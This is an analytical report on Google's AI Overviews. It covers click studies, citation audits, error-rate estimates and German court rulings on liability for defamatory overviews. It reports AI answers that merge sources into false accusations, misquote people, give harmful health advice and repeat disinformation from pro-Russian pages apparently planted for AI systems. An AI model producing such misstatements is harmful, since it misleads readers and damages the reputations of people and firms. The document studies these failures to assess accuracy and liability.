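
Summaries of harms made people less willing to consume the product or support the practice, and changed their views on policy. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on people's willingness or their policy views, although the difference between the two kinds of summary was too small to be sure of. Placing the summary at the top instead of the middle had a small additional effect, but only on attitudes. Benefit summaries worked better on people who knew little about the subject, who are presumably the most likely to look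 it up.

This experiment shows what a one-sided overview can do, but not how often Google's overviews are one-sided. The page was static, the links didn't work, and the web addresses were invented. Participants answered straight after reading, and researchers didn't check whether they later bought raw milk.

People who are worried about their own health may be more careful. In the interviews for *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, people talked through their searches for health information. Roughly a third commented on the overviews. Five said they skipped them, and most of those who read them were sceptical, often because they saw no sources. One remembered Google's AI recommending that people eat rocks. No participant reported stopping at the overview. The interviews took place early in the overviews' history, and Google withdrew the feature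 partway through, according to Allawati and colleagues. People may also check more carefully when an interviewer is listening, so Pew's browsing records are better evidence of everyday habits.

Researchers have run experiments on cars, videos and raw milk, but apparently not on an accusation against a named person or firm, which is the case that matters most for defamation. The effect may not be as large as the one for raw milk, but a smaller effect could still ruin a roofer. A customer with a faint suspicion has little reason to investigate and can call the next roofer on the list, so the firm never hears from them. An experiment could show people the Pellbrook complaint as a link, a quotation and a restatement, then ask whether they would pay a deposit and who they think made the accusation. Without such an experiment, the Munich court's assumption that readers have no reason to check an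 overview rests mostly on browsing data and on experiments about other subjects.

### Do warnings help?

In Agarwal and Sen's study, people who saw Google's AI overviews, along with any notice Google attached that AI can make mistakes, clicked less than people whose overviews were hidden. They might have clicked even less without the notice, so this doesn't show that the notice is useless. Testing its effect would require comparing identical overviews with and without the notice and measuring what readers believed afterwards.

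There is better evidence for warnings about specific statements. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an older model, GPT-3, and the same kind of car problem. For some of them, the tool coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less while writing. Others saw red for doubtful numbers and green for confident ones. On the last task, where the model's first answer was likely to be wrong, the results were as follows:

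- 26% of people chose correctly with no colours.
- 53% did with red only.
- 58% did with red and green.

People who saw red warnings often asked a second question before deciding. The warnings improved their choices, and these people rated the tool about as reliable as the others did.

More than 40% still chose wrongly, even though the researchers had arranged the test so that the doubtful numbers were the wrong ones. They gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task. A real system's confidence may not match its errors so closely. The merged claim about Pellbrook's owner might not be marked red, since each half of it has a source.

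Hedged wording can also make people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Spatharioti and colleagues cite earlier research in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." did this, although the effect depended on the exact words. A notice on every overview can't help in the same way, because it doesn't identify which answers to check. Readers who followed it would check everything and lose the time the overview saved.

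*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) notes that some people make the opposite mistake of distrusting a model's advice, and so lose its benefit. A fair test of a warning should therefore count the correct answers that people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

### Google's objections

Google has long maintained that overviews don't take clicks away from websites, Thubron reports in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. When Pew published its study, Google called the method unrepresentative and said it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day, according to Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*. Pew's 900 Americans in one month are a small sample of Google's users, but Agarwal and Sen later found a similar effect by random assignment in a different group of people. Google could also send billions of clicks a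 day while sending far fewer per search than it used to.

Google's Sundar Pichai said in July 2025 that overviews were driving over 10% more queries of the types that show them, according to *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in how often people searched, but their experiment was too small to contradict Pichai. Their volunteers made about 98 searches each in two weeks, and roughly 42 of these were of a type that shows an overview, so a 10% rise would add about four searches. The people with overviews made five more searches on average, which could easily be chance. Even if the rise is real, it would offset only a small part of a 38% fall in clicks per search.

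Agarwal and Sen's experiment did not support Google's remaining argument, that the clicks websites still get are of higher quality. They found no difference between people with and without overviews in how long they stayed on the sites they visited or how often they left straight away. The argument is still plausible, since an overview might satisfy casual visitors and leave the people who want to read. Google may also have other kinds of quality in mind, such as purchases or subscriptions, which these measures would miss.

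For a firm accused in an overview, though, it matters much more whether readers of the accusation are among the remaining visitors than how long those visitors stay. Only about 8% of the clicks in the experiment came from citations inside overviews, and most readers of an overview clicked nothing. Readers who click may not be checking the claim, and others may be reassured just by seeing links. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), replacing a working link with a broken or irrelevant one did not detectably change how much readers trusted the answer.

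## How often do generated answers distort their sources or repeat harmful ones?

Few readers open the links in an AI overview, so it matters how often the linked pages support what it says. A generated answer can distort a good source, for example by attributing one firm's fraud conviction to another. It can also accurately repeat a bad source, such as a page that recommends a useless cure. A reviewer can find distortions just by comparing the answer with the pages it cites, but has to know what is true to find repeated falsehoods.

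### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of distortion. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the sentence they follow. Citation recall is the share of its sentences that their citations fully support. Suppose a search tool gives this five-sentence answer about Pellbrook Roofing, the invented firm with one angry customer:

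| Sentence | Pages cited | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer complained online of losing a £900 deposit. | Forum thread; website that copied the post | Yes, both |
| Another said the roofers came late but did a good job. | Forum thread | Yes |
| The firm's owner has a conviction for fraud. | Newspaper report | No, it concerns another firm |
| The firm changes its name regularly. | None | No |
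| The owner was in hospital in 2023 and has since retired. | Forum thread | Only the first half |

Three of the answer's five citations support their sentences, so its precision is 60%. Only the first two sentences are fully supported, so its recall is 40%. The link after the last sentence doesn't count because it supports only half of the sentence. If the answer had also linked to a page announcing the owner's retirement, the two links would together have supported the whole sentence, and Liu and colleagues would have counted both. Precision would then be 83% (five out of six) and recall 60%.

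A good answer needs both high precision and high recall. A system could get perfect precision by citing a page for one easily supported sentence and leaving the rest uncited. Liu and colleagues point out that a system that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

Neither measure tests whether a sentence is true. "Pellbrook Roofing takes customers' deposits and then disappears" would count as fully supported because the forum member alleged it, and an answer repeating it could score 100% on both measures even if the allegation were false.

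Liu and colleagues had 34 people check the answers that four early AI search tools (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) each gave to 1,450 queries in early 2023. Average citation precision was 74.5% and average citation recall was 51.5%. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, possibly because a system that copies its sources closely is easy to support but often strays from the question. The models behind these tools are long out of date, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

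### Answers about the news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. The EBU and BBC define a significant issue, in a toolkit for developers, as one that could materially mislead the user.

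Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were all below 25%. But all four had significant accuracy issues at similar rates, between 18% and 22%.

Some of the mistakes could have hurt somebody. One ChatGPT answer concerned a British man whose murder conviction was quashed after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. It stated that the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, they had done so while his appeal was still under way. The journalist who rated the answer called the mistake unfair to the police.

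Attributing a claim to its source doesn't protect readers if the system misquotes the source. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had significant issues with the quote. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity reworded a union leader's statement and apparently made up two other quotes.

The assistants seemed to be improving. Among answers rated by BBC journalists, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, though the samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers. The journalists also asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reports where possible, which few users would do, and they were judging how the assistants had treated their employers' work. They didn't rate ordinary search results or summaries by human writers, so it's hard to know how much worse 45% is than the alternatives.

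Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism compared their test of AI search tools with ordinary search in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review. In February 2025 they took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times.

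The researchers deliberately chose excerpts for which ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results, so Google would have done worse on a random set. Still, the Pellbrook firm would face a similar task if it wanted to find out who had accused it, and the newer tools mostly failed on excerpts that Google could trace.

### Where the 91% comes from

In April 2026 several news outlets reported that Google's AI Overviews were accurate 91% of the time. The figure comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that ran the test at the request of The New York Times. Oumi searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions, and had a language model grade the overviews. Chandler (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews* that 85% were right in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them, and 91% in February 2026, after Google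 switched to Gemini 3.

An overview counted as correct if it contained the answer to the question, whatever else was in it. If someone asked what year a scientist was born, an overview that gave the right year but wrongly added that she had been to prison would still have counted as correct.

Oumi separately checked whether the cited sources supported each claim in an overview, and only 67% of claims passed. Only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% under Gemini 2 to 56% under Gemini 3. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

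Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes", objecting that people don't normally search for things like the SimpleQA questions and that some of the official answers are wrong. Google prefers a fact-checked subset about a quarter of the size. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. That addresses the wrong answers but not the untypical questions, so the 91% doesn't establish how accurate overviews are in general.

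The 67% figure has a different weakness. Google's links often point to a particular passage, and Oumi checked claims against that passage, not the whole page. It had little choice, because outsiders can't tell what text the model read. But a claim supported only elsewhere on the page would have counted as unsupported, so the true rate of support is probably higher.

### How often do the links back the answer up?

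Two other audits in 2026 checked whole pages and got different results. Xu and colleagues collected overviews on trending US searches and found that the cited pages supported 89% of claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, asked Google 3,611 health questions in September and estimated that 57% of the statements with citations were supported.

| Audit | Questions | Compared with | Supported |
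|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | Difficult factual questions | Passages that the links pointed to | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending US searches | Full text of cited pages | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions | Text of cited pages | 57% of cited statements |

The subject matter doesn't explain the gap, because health was the best-supported topic in Xu and colleagues' collection, at 95%. That figure comes from only 74 overviews, though, and most of them probably answered much shorter queries than Agnoli and colleagues' questions, which averaged 44 words and were sometimes several paragraphs long. But when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at their shorter questions, their main results hardly changed.

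Some of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Xu and colleagues split each overview into about 13 single-fact claims. The overviews Agnoli and colleagues studied averaged 283 words but only about seven statements, so a typical statement could contain several facts. If the sources support 89% of single facts, they will fully support a statement with three independent facts only about 70% of the time.

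The checking software also differed. Agnoli and colleagues used a stricter program, which approved 54% of a 100-statement sample when human readers approved 67%. Their 57% figure is adjusted for this, but because the sample was small, the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues' program accepted claims even when the page supported them only in broader terms.

The audits' results are closer when counted by overview instead of by claim. About half of the overviews Oumi checked contained at least one unsupported claim, as did 58% of those Xu and colleagues checked. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of all claims were unsupported, including 7.0% that no cited page mentioned and 2.7% that a cited page contradicted. For example, one overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around without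 entering orbit. The researchers couldn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5%.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was. Overviews with no citations did about as well as the rest when marked against doctors' criteria. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was answering mostly from its training or had written the answer first and found links for it afterwards. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes a similar result from SourceCheckup, an earlier check of medical answers, in which working links did not ensure that the sources supported the answer.

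This is fairly reassuring for common questions, but much less so for questions about a small roofing firm like Pellbrook. Head injuries come up thousands of times in a model's training data, so its unsupported advice about them will often be sound, though not always. One overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Pellbrook may hardly appear in the training data, so if the retrieved pages don't support a claim about it, the model probably has nothing better to go on.

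### Sixteen thousand errors a second?

A June 2026 essay in The Guardian, also published on Schneier on Security as *AI and Liability*, estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. The essay applies a 10% error rate to 5 trillion Google searches a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate assumes that every search shows an overview.

The table redoes the sum with other shares. The last column uses Oumi's 9% in place of the rounded 10%.

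| Share of searches with an overview | Where the share comes from | Errors per second at 10% | At 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumed in the essay | 15,900 | 14,300 |
| 50% | Assumed by Chandler | 7,900 | 7,100 |
| 43% | Similarweb, July 2026 | 6,800 | 6,100 |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen, early 2026 | 6,700 | 6,000 |
| 18% | Pew, March 2025 | 2,900 | 2,600 |

Agarwal and Sen's 42% is the best match because it dates from the same winter as Oumi's second round. Using it gives about 6,000 wrong overviews a second, a little over a third of the published figure. The worldwide number is probably lower, because the 42% is an American figure and Google shows overviews less often in some other countries. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), overviews appeared for 81% of the test queries from the United States and 65% of those from Germany.

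The error rate is the less certain of the two figures in the calculation. SimpleQA's questions are harder than most Google searches, which would make 9% too high, but Oumi ignored mistakes in the rest of each overview, which would make it too low. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "thousands a second."

According to the essay, most of these errors are benign. But at 6,000 wrong overviews a second, even one false accusation per million would add up to about 189,000 a year.

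### When the source itself is bad

In one case from the EBU and BBC study, someone at Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The answer treated a satirical radio segment as evidence and repeated its crude pun. It also slightly altered a quote and linked to the wrong video, but even a perfectly accurate summary of the segment would have misled the reader.

In a more serious case, Wired reported in October 2024 that Google's AI Overviews were giving average IQ scores for whole countries, such as 80 for Pakistan. The figures came from Richard Lynn, a psychologist who used them to argue that some races are less intelligent than others. Other researchers have long criticized his samples as tiny and unrepresentative. The overview repeated Lynn's number correctly, so it would have passed a check of citation precision. Wired's journalist was investigating particular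 searches, so the report doesn't include a rate for how often such answers appear.

Agnoli and colleagues measured how often overviews gave harmful health advice. They took their questions from HealthBench, a collection OpenAI built with doctors, who wrote marking criteria for each question. Some criteria name a mistake to avoid, such as recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made one. For example, one overview advised checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days.

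This doesn't mean that one health overview in five is dangerous. The doctors wrote these warnings where they expected mistakes, so the rate should be lower for ordinary health questions. GPT-4.1 did the marking, although it agreed with doctors slightly more closely than they agreed with each other. Overviews recommended care with the right urgency in 94.9% of 413 emergency questions, and most of the accuracy marks they lost were for omissions. The researchers didn't trace each harmful claim to a page, so the 22.2% includes both bad advice from sources and bad advice the model introduced.

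They also didn't score the ordinary search results against the doctors' criteria, which would have shown whether readers were better off without the overview. They did compare the sources, and found that the overviews cited fewer than half of the top five ordinary results and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and less on hospitals and government agencies. The pages the overviews cited scored slightly lower on four of six standard measures of credibility.

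That seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that overviews cite more credible sites than the first page of results. But the overviews' advantage depends on counting the whole page, about half of which was links to social media and other user posts. The top ordinary result was more credible on average than the overview's sources (0.78 against 0.74), and the top five were about as credible as those sources. Since people mostly look at the first few results, an overview's sources are no better than the ones they would have seen anyway.

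A single results page can also give two different answers. Hu and colleagues audited searches about baby care and pregnancy and found that when Google showed both an AI overview and a featured snippet, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases, which could alert a careful parent that something is wrong.

### Conspiracy theories, propaganda and planted pages

A user's wording can lead to an answer that includes bad material. For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) searched Google over a week in January 2026 for chemtrails and the 15-minute city. Chemtrails is the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to alter the weather. The 15-minute city is an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents. The study compared neutral searches with ones a believer might type, such as "15 minute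 city segregation".

The overviews for believers' searches mostly rejected the theories, though often with little more than the label "misinformation". Overviews about chemtrails, a theory Google had addressed in its rankings years earlier, had few problems, but 12.5% of those about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The ordinary results also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories, though readers could at least see where those came from.

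Chatbots can avoid repeating falsehoods by refusing to answer, but they now refuse less often. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. The EBU and BBC cite its finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. During that year, the chatbots had started searching the web, which let them answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to whatever people had published about those events.

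A network of pro-Russian websites known as Pravda publishes huge numbers of articles that few people read, and many researchers suspect they are meant for search engines and AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate in a study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Of the answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site.

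The two results are compatible. NewsGuard asked about claims that the network was already pushing, and some of its prompts imitated people who wanted to spread them. Alyukov and colleagues found that the Pravda links turned up mainly on narrow questions that reputable outlets had written little about. On a well-covered subject, planted pages have to compete with thousands of better ones. A small firm or private individual usually lacks this protection, because there may be only a handful of pages about them.

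## Is the operator liable for a generated answer under German and EU law?

A firm that finds a false accusation about itself in an AI overview can ask a German court to order the operator to stop showing it. The outcome depends mostly on whether the court sees the overview as the operator's own content or as other people's content rearranged. Two German courts took opposite sides in 2026. A Munich court ruled against Google on 28 May, and a Berlin court ruled on 1 June in favour of a Dublin-based search company that is evidently also Google.

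### Direct and indirect interferers

Under sections 1004 and 823 of the German Civil Code, people can demand that others stop infringing their rights. Companies can too, because German courts recognise their right to a business reputation. German lawyers use the term *Störer*, or interferer, for whoever must stop the infringement. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the interferer was malicious or careless.

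A direct interferer causes the infringement by its own conduct, like a blogger who falsely calls a shopkeeper a fraud. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to someone else's infringement, like the company that hosts the blog. The host is liable only if it had a duty to check or remove the post and failed to do so.

For search engines, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, asks whether the operator only makes pages findable through links or makes their content its own. According to the test as quoted by LG München I, an operator makes content its own when a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that it has visibly taken responsibility for that content. The federal court added that judges should be cautious about finding that an operator has done so.

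In its 2018 judgment on lists of links, the federal court treated the operator as an indirect interferer, which had to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. Small firms will often be unable to show that a violation is obvious. Suppose Pellbrook Roofing were a German firm and told Google that it had never kept anyone's deposit. The forum member says it did, and Google can't tell who is right, so the violation isn't obvious and the link can stay.

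The 2013 judgment on autocomplete was stricter. The operator's program processes users' searches and forms its own combinations of words, so the court found that its activity was not "purely technical, automatic and passive", the phrase the EU Court of Justice uses to decide who counts as an intermediary. The operator was therefore responsible in principle for its suggestions. The federal court limited this liability by asking whether the operator could have prevented the harm and could reasonably be expected to. An operator usually has to act only once it learns of a possible violation.

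### The exemptions in the Digital Services Act

In addition to these national rules, the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 exempts three kinds of intermediary from liability. Article 4 covers services that only transmit information, such as internet access providers, and Article 5 covers temporary copies that make transmission more efficient. Article 6 covers hosts, which store information for their users. A host keeps its exemption as long as it doesn't know about illegal content, or removes it promptly after finding out. The Act lists search engines among the services that may qualify but doesn't assign them to any of the three articles.

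All three exemptions cover only information that somebody else provides, so an operator can't be an intermediary for its own statements. The answer under EU law therefore depends mostly on the same question as under German law, namely whose content the overview is.

Even where an exemption applies, Article 6(4) allows national courts to order a host to end an infringement, and LG München I relied on this in paragraph 28 of its judgment. The exemption therefore matters most in claims for damages. When the claim is for an injunction, German law determines most of what the operator must do.

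### The overviews about the Munich publishers

A publisher and its subsidiary brought the Munich case. The parent company has twelve publishing brands and an online shop, and the subsidiary publishes books and magazines about technology and history.

On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and "scam" produced an overview that described the shop as known for dubious business practices. A search six days later produced a differently worded overview that mentioned indications of scams. Both overviews began with "yes" and cited the law firm's article about another company. Between them, they contained allegations that the parent company lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, billed them after telephone calls that never took place, and ignored their letters.

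On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter and an email demanding that it stop making the claims and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated them. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, and pointed them to an online form. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February the same search still returned an overview that was similar in the main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, Google was showing corrected overviews.

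Google did not admit that the original overviews had appeared. The publishers had saved copies, and the court accepted emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a full results page. A firm that doesn't save a copy could struggle to prove that an overview appeared, because the system generates a new text for each search.

Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer and that the complaints hadn't shown an obvious violation. It said the complaints didn't explain why most of the claims were false, and that it couldn't know whether the publishers were connected to the other firms. It also argued that the claims were partly true, and that the case was no longer urgent because the system had stopped producing the text.

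### Why the court treated the overviews as Google's own

LG München I treated Google as a direct interferer for two main reasons. In paragraph 34, it found that the overviews presented the search results in their own words and order, starting with "yes". It also reasoned that Google had to answer for what the AI produced because Google had introduced it and only Google could influence its algorithms.

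The court gave more weight to its other reason, given in paragraph 35, that the overviews made claims found in none of the linked pages, such as the publishers' supposed connection to the dubious firms. It also doubted that an ordinary search would have shown the law firm's article at all, let alone first.

These reasons have different consequences. The claims missing from the sources resulted from merging information, and they would make Google liable only when its system gets the sources wrong. But every AI overview has its own wording and structure, so if that alone makes an overview Google's own content, all of them are. The court didn't say whether it does.

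It then had to explain why the federal court's rulings didn't protect Google. A search engine can't find out whether a stranger's web page is true, but in paragraph 39 the court pointed out that Google can compare its overview with the pages the overview draws on. Google can do this for a single overview after a complaint. Checking all of them in advance would be harder, since even the programs researchers use to audit overviews often give results that differ from human readers' judgments about whether a page supports a claim.

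In paragraph 40 the court said that people don't need overviews to use the web, because links already make the amount of information manageable. Vetrugno, who approves of the ruling, considers this point central, since the search engine's privilege depended on its being indispensable. But people could manage without autocomplete too, and the federal court still required the operator to act only once it knew about a possible violation. So whether a feature is optional doesn't settle how strict the rule should be.

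The court distinguished autocomplete from overviews on the ground that a suggestion only proposes a question, while an overview answers it, which is a better distinction. Someone who sees "scam" in the search box learns that other people have wondered about it and may well look further, but an overview that answers "yes" leaves the impression that they don't need to.

At the hearing, Google warned that this kind of liability would make it impossible to use AI in search engines. The court noted that Google had offered no evidence for this claim.

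### Can users check the links?

On this point, Google mainly argued that the links show users where the information comes from. It said a sensible user understands that the overview summarises other people's pages and that Google takes no responsibility for them. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can compare the overview with the pages.

In paragraph 43 the court replied that the overviews did more than summarise other people's pages, because they added a connection that none of the pages made. Users' ability to check and disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it. German courts have long held newspapers responsible for headlines that make a complete claim, even though readers could turn to the article inside, and they treat teasers on websites and apps the same way. The court found that an overview is also complete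 in itself and that nothing in its text suggests it might be unreliable, so users have no reason to check it. It added that if everyone did treat overviews as unreliable and opened every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claims for it.

The newspaper comparison supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that a link doesn't cancel a false statement, and Pew's browsing data support the court's assumption that few readers will follow the link. But the comparison doesn't settle whose statement an overview is, which the parties disputed. A newspaper's headline is clearly its own because it publishes both the headline and the article.

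### Does the operator get a warning before it is liable?

A direct interferer is normally liable for a statement even before anyone complains. But the Munich court wrote in paragraph 45 that one could consider requiring Google to check an overview only after someone points out that it may be unlawful. It didn't have to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice and Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources.

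It did reject the idea that Google need act only on obvious violations. In the publishers' complaint, for example, the words "associated with" another company don't look false at first glance, and a reviewer at Google would have to open the law firm's article to discover that it was about someone else. Under the 2018 rule for links, Google would not have had to open the article.

In paragraph 46 the court explained that the older rule would leave victims of a merged claim with nobody to hold responsible. They couldn't sue the people who wrote the source pages, who never made the claim, and they couldn't make Google act unless the falsehood was obvious. For mergers and inventions, this seems to me the most convincing part of the judgment, since otherwise a firm would have to put up with a false accusation because a machine wrote it.

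### Less protection for a machine's opinion

German law protects opinions much more strongly than statements of fact. A court can check whether a statement of fact is true, but an opinion doesn't have to be correct, reasonable or explained. LG München I classed the claim that the publisher was "known for" dubious practices as an opinion because it mixed fact with evaluation. This classification should have helped Google, which can rely on freedom of expression in Germany even though it is a foreign company.

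In paragraph 63, the court gave this freedom less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion. Nobody at Google had formed the view that the publisher was dubious. The court therefore saw the overview mainly as a commercial service and less as Google's contribution to public debate. It also relied on the opinion being based on a false link to other companies.

Google is thus liable as a speaker without getting a speaker's full protection. This is less unfair than it looks, because the two rules have different purposes. A false accusation harms a publisher whether or not its writer believed it, whereas freedom of opinion protects people who have opinions to express. Google would also have had trouble claiming the opinion as its own, because it argued throughout the rest of the case that the overview belonged to other people.

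A harder case would be an overview that calls a roofer "overpriced" on the basis of accurate price comparisons. If courts apply paragraph 63 to opinions based on true facts, an operator might have to remove criticism that a newspaper could print without much risk. The Munich court didn't need to apply the paragraph that broadly, since the facts behind the opinion in its case were false.

### Claims that may have come from customer reviews

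Google also argued that some of the accusations had a real basis. It submitted customer reviews and forum posts in which people complained about subscriptions they had paid for and not received, unjustified payment reminders, poor customer service, and changes to the publisher's names and web addresses. Four claims in the overview resembled these complaints:

- The publishers demand payment from customers who have already paid.
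- They often change names and web addresses to make themselves harder to identify.
- They fail to unlock digital content that customers have bought.
- They can't be reached by telephone and ignore written enquiries.

The court classed all four as statements of fact that could seriously damage the publishers' business. In German law, whoever makes such a statement has to show that it is true, a rule the courts derive from criminal defamation law. The court found in paragraph 80 that Google hadn't done so. A few reviews by unknown users don't establish that the complaints are accurate, and Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked them.

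LG München I also held, in paragraph 81, that Google had made the claims its own, at least insofar as it had used customer reviews to write new statements whose wording didn't appear in them. Google therefore couldn't claim that it had merely linked to what customers wrote.

This goes further than the rest of the judgment. The supposed link to the dubious firms was a claim that no source had made. Here the court accepted that customers might have made the claims, but held Google responsible because it had reworded them. Nearly every sentence in an AI overview rewords a source. If other courts follow this passage, the restatement "Pellbrook Roofing takes customers' deposits and then disappears" would be Google's own statement, and Google would have to show that it is true or stop displaying it.

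Some of the court's earlier reasons don't apply when an overview accurately restates a source. Google could have discovered the false link to the other firms by comparing the overview with its sources, but comparing a restated review with the original would only confirm that somebody had complained. The victim can also pursue the reviewer, who made the accusation, or the review site, which must deal with complaints about it. The remaining reasons are that Google chose the words and that anyone who states a damaging fact must be able to prove it. They may be enough for liability, since Section 186 of the German Criminal Code, which the court cited, covers people who spread an unproven accusation as well as those who start it.

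The passage is also a weak precedent for accurate summaries, because the court did not find that the system had used these reviews. Google submitted them in the case, and the judges wrote only that the claims might have come from such reviews. A case about an overview that cited a customer's complaint and repeated it correctly would be a better test.

### The two claims the publishers lost

The parent company won eight of its ten claims and the subsidiary seven of its nine. Both lost the same two.

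One claim was that the publishers worked with a particular debt collection company. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, so the burden of proof stayed with the publishers. Their sworn statement didn't mention the debt collector.

The other was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, which neither overview said. At most, readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves, and the court held that it couldn't forbid an opinion formed by readers. An implied claim is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers can hardly avoid inferring from the text. Otherwise, speakers would have to anticipate every possible inference and reject it in advance.

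This limits what a firm can do about an unfair selection. Suppose an overview reported three true complaints about Pellbrook, left out fifty satisfied customers, and never called the firm dishonest. Many readers would conclude that it was, but Pellbrook would probably lose under this part of the judgment.

### The opposite view from Berlin

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected an application from a perfume distributor, which objected that AI overviews and AI Mode named cheap imitations of its brands and linked to the sellers. This was a trademark and competition case, but the court also had to decide whether the operator was presenting the answers as its own content, and held that it was not.

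In the judges' view, a normally informed and reasonably attentive user recognises an overview as a new format for search results. Such a user doesn't expect a search engine to create its own content, and can see from the links, snippets and preview images that the AI is summarising other pages. The operator therefore doesn't have to distance itself from the text. The judges thought this would be true even if the AI didn't expressly refer to its source.

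The two courts also disagreed about control. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google could influence the algorithms. The Berlin court found that the operator had no decisive influence on the answer, because the answer depended on which published information matched the query. It even wrote that the operator had no influence on the selection of sources. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own account of its system, which determines when to show an overview, runs additional searches and filters out some topics. The Berlin judges may have meant something narrower, since they also noted that nothing suggested the operator favoured its advertisers.

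Neither court cited evidence about what users think. The low click rates support the Munich court's view that readers rarely check the sources, but they don't show who readers think is speaking. A reader could understand that an overview summarises the web and still not open a link.

The facts of the two rulings are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. In Berlin, nobody argued that the system had made up the imitations, while the Munich overviews accused a publisher of things that other companies had done. A later court could hold operators responsible for claims their systems invent or create by merging sources, but not for accurate summaries. That would mean rejecting both the Berlin court's general statement that users don't expect a search engine to create content and paragraph 81 of the Munich ruling.

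| Feature | Ruling | Whose content? | When must the operator act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of links | Federal Court of Justice, 2018 | The linked pages' | After a specific complaint about an obvious violation |
| Autocomplete | Federal Court of Justice, 2013 | The operator's | After learning of a possible violation |
| AI overview | LG München I, 2026 | The operator's | At the latest after a complaint, even if the violation isn't obvious |
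| AI overview | LG Berlin II, 2026 | Other people's, in a new format | Not decided |

The last entry is open because the perfume distributor told the court it wasn't relying on any failure to act after a complaint. Even under the Berlin approach, an operator that ignored a justified complaint might be liable as an indirect interferer.

### How far the Munich ruling reaches

The Munich judgment is an interim injunction from a court of first instance and doesn't bind other courts. In interim proceedings, the parties only have to make their facts credible, which the publishers did with a sworn statement that they had no connection to the other firms. A full trial could turn up more evidence.

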